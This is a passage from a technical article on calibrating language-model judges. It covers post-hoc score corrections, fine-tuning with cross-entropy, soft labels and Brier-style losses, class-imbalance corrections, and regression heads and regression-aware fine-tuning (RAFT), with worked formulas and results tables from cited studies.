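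Each rating criterion should also have its own correction. In BiGGen Bench, every item has its own grading instructions. None of Subasic and colleagues' methods came close to the accuracy there that they reached elsewhere, presumably because the same score meant different things for different items. For many criteria with few labels each, Morandi suggests a hierarchical model that pulls each criterion's slope and intercept towards the overall average. The experiment covered only one criterion, so it didn't test this.

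Re-scoring a fixed set of graded texts reveals changes in the model but not in the texts it receives. The user can detect changes in the texts by having the reference judge grade a small random sample of recent ones. If corrected scores typically differ from grades by 0.2, the average difference over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drift of 0.1 would be easy to see.

The slope is worth recording at each check. Morandi recommends investigating the prompt once the slope may have dropped below about 0.3, because the judge's scores then barely follow the reference grades. Correcting such scores removes the bias, but it moves almost all of them to the average grade, so the software can no longer use them to separate good texts from bad ones.

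## Fine-tuning the model to write the reference score

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can break ties and put texts in a better order, which a correction fitted afterwards can't do. In next-token fine-tuning, the developer turns each graded text into a prompt followed by its reference score, then trains the model to continue the prompt with that score. For the page about coffee machines, an example might contain the query, the page, the rating instructions and the answer "3". The developer can apply the loss only to the tokens of the score, so that the model doesn't also learn to generate the prompt. Many projects update only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

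### What cross-entropy rewards

Suppose the training set contains many texts that the model can't tell apart, and a share $q(s)$ of them have the grade $s$. If the model gives each score a probability of $p(s)$, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_s q(s)\log p(s) = -\sum_s q(s)\log q(s) + \sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence, which is 0 when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. With enough data, the score-token probabilities therefore match the distribution of grades, and the expected score equals the average grade.

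The loss achieves this even though, when the grade is 0.7, it penalises probability on 0.8 and on 0.0 equally. The model can learn that 0.8 is more plausible than 0.0 only from how often similar texts receive each grade. Lukasik and colleagues' objection to cross-entropy should therefore matter most when there are few training examples.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn to match a distribution in practice. They trained 12 models to produce one random number at a time from a stated mathematical distribution. One version of the training used cross-entropy on numbers drawn from the distribution, and the other used soft targets, which give the correct probability of every possible next token. For example, if 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the target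 after "0." is 0.8 for "7" and 0.2 for "8".

On distributions that weren't in the training data, both versions reduced the distance between the models' numbers and the correct distribution by a median factor of two to four. Training on drawn numbers used about ten times as many updates, but the two versions performed about equally well when the number of updates was the same. Fine-tuning can therefore at least partly reverse the concentrated probabilities that Jang and colleagues found in tuned models, though some models became worse at arithmetic. Rating is harder than this task because the model has to infer the distribution of grades from the text.

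### Scores written digit by digit

A score with several digits requires a chain of predictions. The first decimal picks one of ten intervals, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and the second divides that interval into ten more. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, prove that a model that writes numbers this way can approximate any smooth distribution, provided it is flexible enough to learn the probabilities. For binary digits, the error in the estimated distribution is approximately

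$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy + \frac{2^k}{N}$$

where $f$ is the true density, $k$ is the number of digits and $N$ is the number of observed values. Each extra digit divides the first term, the rounding error, by four. It also doubles the second term, the noise, because each interval contains fewer observations.

Song and Bahri tried this on a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 16,384 observations, the formula gives errors of 0.0041, 0.0027 and 0.0041 for four, five and six binary digits, and five digits also did about the best in their simulation. Five binary digits distinguish only 32 values, so two decimals would be finer than the data support. With less data and more than nine digits, their network did better than the formula predicts, perhaps because it tends to learn smooth distributions.

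Song and Bahri also compared ordinary regression heads with small networks that write numbers digit by digit, using tabular data. The digit-writing networks did at least as well on most real-world tasks, although cross-entropy does not measure how far a predicted number is from the target. However, these networks had one token per digit and could produce only valid numbers. Song and Bahri expect language models with other tokenisers to do worse.

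Once a model has learned the distribution of scores, the user can summarise it with statistics other than the mean or the most likely score. The median, for example, minimises expected absolute error.

### How the labels shape the scores

The kind of label used in fine-tuning determines whether the written score, the expected score or both will be accurate. Suppose a model can't tell the answers in a group apart, and 70% of graders would accept each one. The table shows what the model would learn from unlimited data with each kind of label.

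| Label for each answer | Token probabilities | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader's verdict, 0 or 1 | 0.3 on 0, 0.7 on 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Majority verdict of a large panel | 1.0 on 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average verdict of a large panel | 1.0 on 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | 1.0 on 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fine-tuning on single verdicts produces a calibrated expected score, but the written score is polarised. Majority verdicts distort both scores because they discard the verdicts of the 30% of graders who disagreed. Averages make the written score accurate, but the token probabilities no longer reflect the graders' disagreement. Averages from a small panel are also noisy. With ten graders, the standard error in this example is 0.14.

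A soft label gives the model a target probability for each score, which keeps the whole distribution of the graders' scores. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges on soft labels instead of the majority label. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) uses the share of people who answered "True" as the target probability for that token. Cross-entropy with a soft label equals the average loss over the graders' labels, so a developer whose software doesn't support soft labels can list each text once per grader, with that grader's score as the label.

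Rounding loses information in image-quality scoring. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that divides average ratings from 1 to 5 into five equal ranges, labelled from "bad" to "excellent". Images with averages of 3.38 and 3.49 get different labels, "fair" and "good", because the boundary is at 3.4. On the KonIQ dataset, converting the labels back to numbers gives an average error of 0.302.

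The researchers instead treat each image's human ratings as a normal curve and calculate how much of the curve falls into each level. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the image at 3.38 gets about 0.51 on "fair" and 0.39 on "good", while the image at 3.49 gets 0.46 and 0.45. The two images now have similar labels, and the error from converting ratings to labels falls to 0.008 on KonIQ. The trained model's correlation with human ratings was 1.3% higher than earlier methods' on KonIQ and 4.6% higher on a dataset it hadn't trained on.

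### Training sets dominated by one grade

If more than half of the training texts have a grade of 4 and the model can only weakly predict a text's grade, 4 will be the most probable score for almost every text. Greedy decoding will then output 4 nearly every time, even if the token probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had this problem with Themis, a judge trained on GPT-4's five-point ratings, in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*. In its training data, 56% of the scores were 4, and the model wrote 4 too often. Removing some of those examples cut the average absolute error from 1.068 to 0.908. *MSA at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which evaluated AI mathematics tutors, found that single fine-tuned models often gave uncertain cases the most common label. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which used model judges to develop a recommendation system, found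 that resampling improved accuracy on rare labels.

A test set with the same imbalance can hide the fault. For example, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of SummEval's consistency ratings are 5. A model that always answered 5 would pass the basic version of the paper's test, so the paper proposes giving rare grades more weight.

Balancing the training set has a cost, however, because the model learns the wrong frequencies. *SciEval* (2026), which grades science teaching materials from 0 to 3, reduced the share of 0s from 43.1% to 28.5% and raised the share of 1s from 3.7% to 11.2%. The shares of 2s and 3s went from 21.3% to 27.7% and from 31.9% to 32.5%. A model that learned these new frequencies would give 1s too often on ordinary materials. The developer can undo the shift in the token probabilities:

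$$p_{\text{real}}(s) \propto p(s)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(s)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{real}}(s)$ and $\pi_{\text{train}}(s)$ are the shares of grade $s$ in the real collection and in the training set. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 to the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. With SciEval's shares, the corrected probabilities are 0.37, 0.12, 0.38 and 0.12, and the expected score falls from 1.40 to 1.25. The formula assumes that resampling changed how common each grade is but not what texts with that grade look like. If only the written score is available, a post-hoc correction fitted to a representative sample is a good alternative.

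*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports that models trained on the real label frequencies did worse on rare labels. Balancing the training data is therefore most useful when rare grades matter and the developer can correct the frequencies afterwards.

### Calibrated probabilities behind written 0s and 1s

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) shows how well training on single 0/1 labels can work. In its case study, two Ministral 3 models predicted whether a user of the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu would like or dislike a comment. The prompt contained 3 to 72 of the user's earlier reactions, and the model answered 1 for like or 0 for dislike. The probability of a 1 is therefore the probability of an event, the user liking the comment, and not a rating.

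The models were trained for one pass over 57,185 reactions from 3,247 users and tested on 13,759 reactions from 783 other users. Calibration error here is the gap between the probability of the chosen digit and how often that digit was right.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, before | 53.6% | 0.2004 | 0.587 |
| 8B model, after | 75.8% | 0.0056 | 0.825 |
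| 3B model, before | 49.1% | 0.1650 | 0.613 |
| 3B model, after | 70.9% | 0.0087 | 0.760 |
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.0642 | 0.549 |

Before training, both models were less accurate and less well calibrated than a baseline that used each user's past share of likes. After training, they were well calibrated and much better at separating likes from dislikes, so they had learned more than the overall frequency of likes.

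The low calibration error applies only to the token probabilities. The 8B model still writes 0 or 1, and 24.2% of those digits are wrong. Treating each written digit as a certain prediction would give a calibration error of 0.24, about 43 times as high.

The conditions were favourable, with tens of thousands of examples and test users from the same website. Schwager and colleagues didn't test the models on another site, where likes might be more or less common.

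### Training a judge to write a probability

The simplest way to calibrate the written number is to fine-tune on averaged labels. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to compare two answers and write the probability that the second was better. Each label was the average of several votes by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played various personas.

The researchers compared two ways to train on 50,000 votes. Fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, so the model learned to write averages such as 0.7. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. For a written probability $c$ and a vote $y$ of 0 or 1, the reward was $1-(c-y)^2$. The table shows results on 1,000 other pairs, each with ten votes.

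| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written probability, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuning on averages | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

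Fine-tuning improved both models' written probabilities. For Gemma, however, temperature scaling had lower errors than fine-tuning on both measures and the lowest calibration error in the table, although the paper concludes that its training methods consistently beat the alternatives. Temperature scaling fits a single number and leaves the model unchanged, so it is worth trying first. But it can't improve the model's choices, as fine-tuning did for Gemma. Agreement with the majority vote was 83.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 80.7% for the token probabilities.

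Reinforcement learning had the lowest squared error for both models. The researchers attribute this to its wider variety of pairs, but the comparison changed both the training method and the number of pairs, so it can't separate their effects. Some of the squared error is unavoidable because each test label is an average of ten votes. If the votes are independent, even a judge that always wrote the true probability would have an expected squared error of up to 0.025.

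The researchers also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs that three people had labelled. Gemma agreed with the human majority on 68.6% of pairs after fine-tuning and 73.2% after reinforcement learning, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This is evidence that the judges choose well between answers, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are well calibrated.

### Predicting another judge's scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings as labels instead of votes. In its method, SEE, a model answers a request and then rates its own answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These ratings are meant to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 will give the same answer. The evidence covers only a model's ratings of its own answers.

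SEE alternates between two phases 15 times, using only 160 requests. The reinforcement learning phase rewards good answers and accurate predictions. The fine-tuning phase replaces the model's five scores with GPT-5.4's and applies cross-entropy to those score tokens only. Most of GPT-5.4's scores are in the middle of the scale, so random sampling would yield few very high or low ones. SEE therefore sorts the examples into 25 cells, one for each combination of the five qualities and five score ranges, and draws from each cell in turn.

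They use "calibration" to mean $(1-\text{MAE}/9)^2$, where MAE is the average absolute difference between the model's scores and GPT-5.4's. This measures agreement with GPT-5.4, not calibration as defined here, and higher values mean closer agreement. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on four sets of requests.

| Version | HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
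| No training | 0.632 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.504 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.547 | 0.541 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| SEE without balanced sampling | 0.707 | 0.722 | 0.600 | 0.589 |
| SEE | 0.731 | 0.746 | 0.609 | 0.609 |

On HelpSteer2, the rise from 0.632 to 0.731 means the average error fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3. Fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement on every set except AlpacaEval. Balanced sampling added between 0.009 and 0.024. The untrained model was worst at predicting very high and very low scores, while SEE did about equally well across the scale.

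In one example, a user asked why the browser in the flashcard program Anki kept closing. The untrained model rated its answer 8 for helpfulness, but GPT-5.4 gave it a 2. After training, the model wrote a somewhat better answer and rated it 5, as did GPT-5.4.

After fine-tuning alone, GPT-5.4's average rating of the model's answers on Arena-Hard, converted to a 0–1 scale, fell from 0.568 to 0.472, even though the loss covered only the score tokens. Updating the weights to change the scores can affect everything the model writes. Because each version rated its own answers, some of the improvement in agreement may come from answers that were easier to rate.

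Agreement also improved when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers instead of GPT-5.4, rising from 0.585 to 0.670 on HelpSteer2. The researchers had no human ratings of these answers, and they trained each version only once.

They conclude that the model could largely predict the judge's scores before training. GPT-5.4's score was among the untrained model's five most probable scores 77.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and SEE raised this to 87.8%. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a method that trains only a few artificial tokens in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The paper attributes much of the improvement to better use of the scale. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed a toxicity scale before tuning.

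If the model only misuses the scale, a linear correction can fix the scores with less work than fine-tuning, even when the scale is reversed. Fine-tuning is more worthwhile when the model also ranks the texts poorly, as with Indeed's candidate ranker.

### A loss that favours the true probability

Averaged labels require several graders per text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this with a loss that trains a model to write intermediate numbers even though every label is 0 or 1. Their method concerns verbalised confidence: the model answers a question and states how likely it is to be right, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model writes confidence $c$ with probability $q(c)$, the tokenised Brier loss is

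$$\ell = \sum_c q(c)\,(y-c)^2$$

Suppose answers of a certain kind are right with probability $p$. Always writing $c$ then has an expected loss of

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (p-c)^2$$

The first term on the right is the same whatever the model writes, and the second is 0 only if $c = p$. With $p = 0.7$, the costs are:

| Confidence written | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
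| Expected loss | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

If the model spreads its probability over several numbers, its expected loss is the weighted average of their losses, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number with the smallest loss. That number is the permitted value closest to $p$. Training with cross-entropy on the same labels would instead put 0.7 on "1" and 0.3 on "0", which gives a tokenised Brier loss of 0.42.

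The loss also equals

$$\ell = (y-\mu)^2 + \sum_c q(c)(c-\mu)^2, \qquad \mu = \sum_c c\,q(c)$$

The second term penalises spread, so a fully trained model's written score and expected score would be almost the same, and the spread of its token probabilities would no longer indicate uncertainty. The derivation also works for grades between 0 and 1, with the average grade in place of $p$, but the paper doesn't test the loss on ratings.

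The researchers trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other sets.

| Model | Calibration error on HotpotQA, before | After | Average AUROC on five sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.522 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.616 | 0.686 |

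Qwen's confidence remained far too high. The proof describes the scores that minimise the loss, but training may not get close to them. The results also depended on the training questions. When Llama trained on school mathematics problems instead, its error on HotpotQA was 0.231.

In another test, closer to the task of rating other texts, Llama learned to estimate whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Its average calibration error was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

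ConfTuner can make a model's final confidence contradict the reasoning before it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-14B, which sometimes mentions a confidence in its reasoning before giving the final one. The two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28.0% of those cases, compared with 0.5% for the original model. In a typical case, the reasoning ended with a confidence of about 60%, and the model then wrote 20. ConfTuner's loss applies only to the final number, so the training doesn't keep that number consistent with the reasoning.

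### When more training makes scores worse

Training with cross-entropy makes the model's probabilities match the distribution of grades only if the model learns from similar texts as a group. After several epochs, it may recognise individual training texts. If each text has one label, the loss is then lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1. Token probabilities can therefore be accurate after one epoch but too extreme after five.

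*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes confidence scores for translations, answers to questions and solutions to mathematics problems. It covered six models and 12 kinds of score, calculated from token probabilities, repeated outputs or both. None was a rating written by the model. The paper's measure is 1 if the scores put the outputs in the best possible order and 0 if the order is random, so it tests discrimination, although the paper calls it calibration.

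Fine-tuning made the scores worse in 112 of 216 combinations (43 statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant). The largest drop from one epoch to the next was 0.290, but this was the most extreme of many comparisons. Between the first and last epochs, the scores got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those declines were statistically significant. The evidence that fine-tuning changes confidence scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that later epochs make them worse.

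Checking each epoch still takes little compute. The developer can save the model after every epoch, score the same held-out texts with each version, and choose the version with the lowest squared error and a calibration plot close to the diagonal. The held-out texts should have the real mix of grades, even if the training set is balanced. The final figures should come from a different set of texts.

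## Regression heads and regression-aware fine-tuning

Cross-entropy training teaches a model how often each grade occurs, so it gets the average score right only indirectly. Regression heads and regression-aware fine-tuning train on squared error, which targets the average directly. With either method, scores usually stop piling up at the ends of the scale and seldom reach the ends at all. This may be exactly right, or it may be a sign that the training failed.

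### From a text to a number

A language model produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, but a regression head takes only one list for the whole text. Reducing the many lists to one is called pooling. The developer can use the last token's list, which is the only one that can reflect the entire text in a model that processes text from left to right, or average the lists of all the tokens. The developer can also skip the lists and use the logit of one chosen token as the score.

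Lukasik and colleagues compared several of these choices by predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews with a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The root mean squared error (RMSE), in stars, was 0.50 with averaging and 0.51 with a single token's logit. Taking the highest or lowest value of each number across the tokens was far worse, at 1.32 and 1.38.

A linear layer then turns the pooled list into a score, which can fall outside the scale. If grades run from 0 to 1, lowering a score of 1.07 to 1 always reduces the error, because no grade is above 1. A sigmoid function also keeps scores in range, but its output never quite reaches 0 or 1.

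The scale of the labels affects training. Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, convert each grade to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, train the head on those values and convert its outputs back to grades. Without this step, every head they tried learned to predict the average grade for every text.

Su and Lease also replace squared error with Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. This makes training less sensitive to odd labels but can worsen calibration when grades are lopsided. Suppose 70% of the grades are 1, the rest are 0, and the head can't distinguish the texts, so it gives them all the same score. Squared error is lowest when that score is 0.70, the average grade, while Huber loss with a threshold of one standard deviation is lowest at 0.80.

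The developer can train only the head, or train the language model too. Lukasik and colleagues used RoBERTa, an older model with 356 million parameters, to predict the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. With averaged lists in both cases, the RMSE was 1.08 when the model's weights stayed fixed and 0.63 when they could change.

A head may also extract information that the written score leaves out. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted small predictors, each using a few dozen features, to the internal states of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as these models graded news summaries. The predictors usually agreed with expert ratings more closely than the models' own scores did. However, only the predictors were trained on expert ratings, which may explain some of their advantage.

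### Why good predictions avoid the ends

For any group of texts that a head can't tell apart, the score with the lowest squared error is their average grade. An ideal head therefore outputs the conditional mean, $\hat{y}(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, and the variance of the grades splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat{y}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)\big]$$

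The last term is the variation that the head can't predict. Unless it is 0, the scores vary less than the grades. If the head explains a share $R^2$ of the variance, then

$$\operatorname{SD}(\hat{y}) = \sqrt{R^2}\cdot\operatorname{SD}(y)$$

When the grades have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the scores explain a quarter of their variance, the scores have a standard deviation of $0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.15$.

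Grades spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.29, and 10% of them are above 0.9. If the head's scores follow a normal curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, only about 0.4% are above 0.9. A filter that keeps texts scored above 0.9 would discard nearly all the texts that deserve to pass. This happens even though the scores are perfectly calibrated, because the head can't distinguish the texts that deserve a 0.9 from the rest.

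Scores can also be spread too narrowly. The table compares four sets of scores for grades with a standard deviation of 0.30. All four have the correct average, and the first three rank the texts equally well, with a correlation of 0.5. The slope is for the line that predicts grades from scores.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Slope | Mean squared error | Concordance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
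| Conditional mean | 0.15 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.40 |
| Squeezed too far | 0.075 | 2 | 0.073 | 0.24 |
| Stretched to match the grades | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Same score for every text | 0 | undefined | 0.090 | 0 |

The slope equals the correlation multiplied by $\operatorname{SD}(y)/\operatorname{SD}(\hat{y})$, so it is 1 when the ratio of the scores' spread to the grades' spread equals the correlation. For example, if the correlation is 0.5, the scores should have half the grades' spread. If they have only a quarter of the grades' spread, a linear correction will help. If both the spread and the correlation are near 0, the head has collapsed to a constant, and no correction will help.

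Stretching good scores until they are as spread out as the grades raises their squared error to that of a constant prediction, but also gives them the highest concordance correlation in the table. A developer who picks a head by concordance or quadratic weighted kappa will therefore tend to choose one whose scores are too spread out to be calibrated.

Stretching does help when the original scale is badly off. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) adjusted predictions to bring their distribution closer to that of the true values. For zero-shot estimates from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this reduced the average absolute error from 10.95 to 8.25. Most correlations rose only slightly, as expected from a change of scale.

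Written scores can have too narrow a spread as well. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), 18 models graded 1,000 school essays without training. They gave 97% of their scores as 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores, and the typical model's scores had about 0.62 times the human spread. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the narrower spread. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. An ideal predictor would have no average error in either group, because an essay's length can be determined from its text.

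### Squared error on the expected score

Regression-aware fine-tuning, which Lukasik and colleagues call RAFT, needs no new layer. The model gives each permitted score $s$ a probability $p(s \mid x)$, and training minimises

$$\ell_{\text{RAFT}} = \Big(y - \sum_s s\,p(s \mid x)\Big)^2$$

If the reference grade is 3 and the model gives "2" and "4" a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is 0. Cross-entropy would heavily penalise the same probabilities because "3" has a probability of 0.

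The formula omits the usual division by the total probability of the permitted scores. Su and Lease object that any probability on other tokens then pulls the score towards 0, so a low score may only mean that the model was likely to write something else. Training seems to prevent this problem. When Lukasik and colleagues added the division, the RMSE on sentence similarity stayed at 0.63 for a small PaLM 2 model and 0.53 for a large one.

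Three lemmas in the paper explain why squared error might work better than cross-entropy. The first is that, on a scale from 0 to $N$, the score a model writes can be half the scale away from the correct average, however close the model's probabilities are to the true ones. For example, suppose that 51% of the grades for some group of texts are 0 and 49% are 4, but the model estimates these shares as 49% and 51%. The average grade is 1.96, but greedy decoding outputs 4.

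According to the second lemma, the expected score can also be wrong after cross-entropy training. If the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$, the squared error of the expected score can be at least $(N/4)^2\varepsilon$. This bound is much milder than the first lemma's. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it shows only that the error can reach 2.5% of the scale, and it shrinks to 0 as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. In the example above, the expected score is 2.04, only 0.08 too high.

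The third lemma states that a model with the lowest possible RAFT loss predicts exactly the conditional mean, provided the permitted scores include the lowest and highest possible grades. This works because any number between those two grades is a weighted average of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, a model can express 2.7 by giving "4" a probability of 0.675 and "0" a probability of 0.325, so the developer doesn't need a token for every possible grade.

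### How RAFT compares with heads and cross-entropy

Lukasik and colleagues tested these methods on three categories of Amazon reviews, with 10,000 training examples each, and on 4,887 sentence pairs with human similarity grades. They trained all the weights of Gemma 2 models. The table gives the RMSE, in stars for reviews and in points on a 0-to-5 scale for similarity.

| Texts and model size | Zero-shot, written | Zero-shot, expected | Cross-entropy, written | Cross-entropy, expected | Head | RAFT |
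|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless, 2B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Wireless, 9B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Personal care, 2B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Personal care, 9B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Music, 2B | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Music, 9B | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Similarity, 2B | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
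| Similarity, 9B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Most of the benefit came from training on squared error, whether through a head or RAFT. RAFT beat the head by at most 0.04 in these tests. With a 27-billion-parameter model, RAFT did better on wireless reviews (0.44 against 0.50) but slightly worse on music (0.49 against 0.47). On MovieLens, a film-rating task with about 800,000 examples, the errors were 0.95 for cross-entropy, 0.91 for the head and 0.89 for RAFT.

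The large gap between cross-entropy and RAFT on reviews is less convincing than it looks, because the cross-entropy training seems to have gone badly. On music, the 9B model's error had a standard deviation of 0.35 across three runs. The 27B model's error was barely lower than its zero-shot error, falling from 0.87 to 0.83 on wireless products and from 1.26 to 1.23 on music. On sentence similarity, where cross-entropy training worked for the two smaller models, RAFT's error was only 0.02 or 0.03 lower than the error of the cross-entropy model's expected score.

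*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) tests RAFT on grading AI answers, which is closer to what most users of model scores want. Using Mistral 7B without reasoning, it reports an average correlation with reference scores of 0.623 for RAFT and 0.488 for cross-entropy with written scores. The two methods differ in both the loss and how the score was read from the model, so averaging alone may account for some of the gain.

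Lukasik and colleagues attribute RAFT's advantage over heads to pre-training. Before any fine-tuning, RAFT's output is already the model's expected score, while a new head is untrained. When they replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, the head did better than RAFT, with an error of 0.94 compared with 1.85 for the 2B model on wireless reviews. Making the head more flexible helped little. A two-layer network on top of the logits reduced the 2B model's error from 0.51 to 0.48 and left the 9B model's at 0.46. Letting RAFT learn its own value for each score token didn't improve its predictions.

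The digits themselves mattered surprisingly little. The 2B model's error on wireless reviews was 0.47 with the usual digits. It was 0.48 both when the letters "a" to "e" stood for one to five stars and when the digits were reversed, so that "5" meant one star. Only month names raised the error much, to 0.83, and they barely hurt the 9B model. RAFT may therefore benefit more from the pretrained model's ability to read text than from what it has learned about numbers.

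### The written score can stay extreme

RAFT's loss depends only on the average of the score distribution. If the grade is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the loss is 0 when all the probability is on "2". The loss is also 0 when half the probability is on "0" and half on "4", because the average is still 2, even though the model then writes only 0 or 4.

One of the paper's variants shows that expected scores can be accurate even when the scores a model would write are useless. It calculates the score as five times the probability of the token "5", ignoring all other tokens. A review with a score of 3 therefore has a probability of 0.6 on "5", and greedy decoding would write "5" for it, as it would for every review with a score above 2.5. The variant's error on wireless reviews was still only 0.48 for the 2B model, and for the 9B model it matched ordinary RAFT at 0.45.

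The evidence is less direct for ordinary RAFT with the digits 1 to 5. Lukasik and colleagues found that the entropy of the digit probabilities rose on average when they trained the 2B model on sentence similarity, so the model was not moving its probability onto a single score. But entropy doesn't distinguish between probability spreading to neighbouring scores and probability spreading to the two ends. The paper doesn't report how accurate the written scores were after RAFT.

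A user of a RAFT model should therefore always calculate the expected score. If people will also read the number the model writes, the developer can add a cross-entropy term to the loss to reward probability on the reference score itself, as *REAL* (2026) and *TRACT* do.

Penalising the spread of the probabilities, as ConfTuner's loss does, would also bring the written and expected scores together. Lukasik and colleagues tried a loss of this type on sentence similarity with the 9B model and got an error of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for RAFT. (Their main results give 0.51 for the same model and task.) Such a loss pushes the model towards whole numbers when the grades are fractions, but rounding adds too little error to explain 0.98, so the training probably went wrong.

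### A better head for a frozen model

Averaging the representations of all the tokens can hide a detail that decides the grade, such as one mistranslated word. Su and Lease designed the RELISH head to find such details while the language model stays frozen. The head starts with a list of 256 numbers learned in training. It compares this list with each token's representation, gives each token a weight and updates the list with the weighted representations. After three rounds, a linear layer turns the list into a score.

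They tested it with four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on six datasets: two of sentence similarity, three of translation quality and one of computer code graded by experts. The table gives averages over all of them and three training runs. The error is the RMSE as a percentage of each dataset's scale.

| Method | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, written | 0.550 | 25.1% |
| 128 graded examples in the prompt | 0.523 | 22.2% |
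| Zero-shot, expected score | 0.560 | 25.5% |
| Linear head on averaged lists, frozen model | 0.444 | 23.1% |
| Small neural network on averaged lists, frozen model | 0.563 | 17.8% |
| Cross-entropy, written | 0.572 | 18.9% |
| Cross-entropy, expected score | 0.618 | 17.9% |
| RAFT | 0.661 | 15.7% |
| RELISH | 0.729 | 12.6% |

The simplest head, a linear layer on a frozen model, had a lower correlation than asking the model for a score. The small neural network had about as many trainable weights as RELISH, which suggests that how RELISH reads the tokens matters more than its size. One round of reading already worked well, and further rounds helped for most models.

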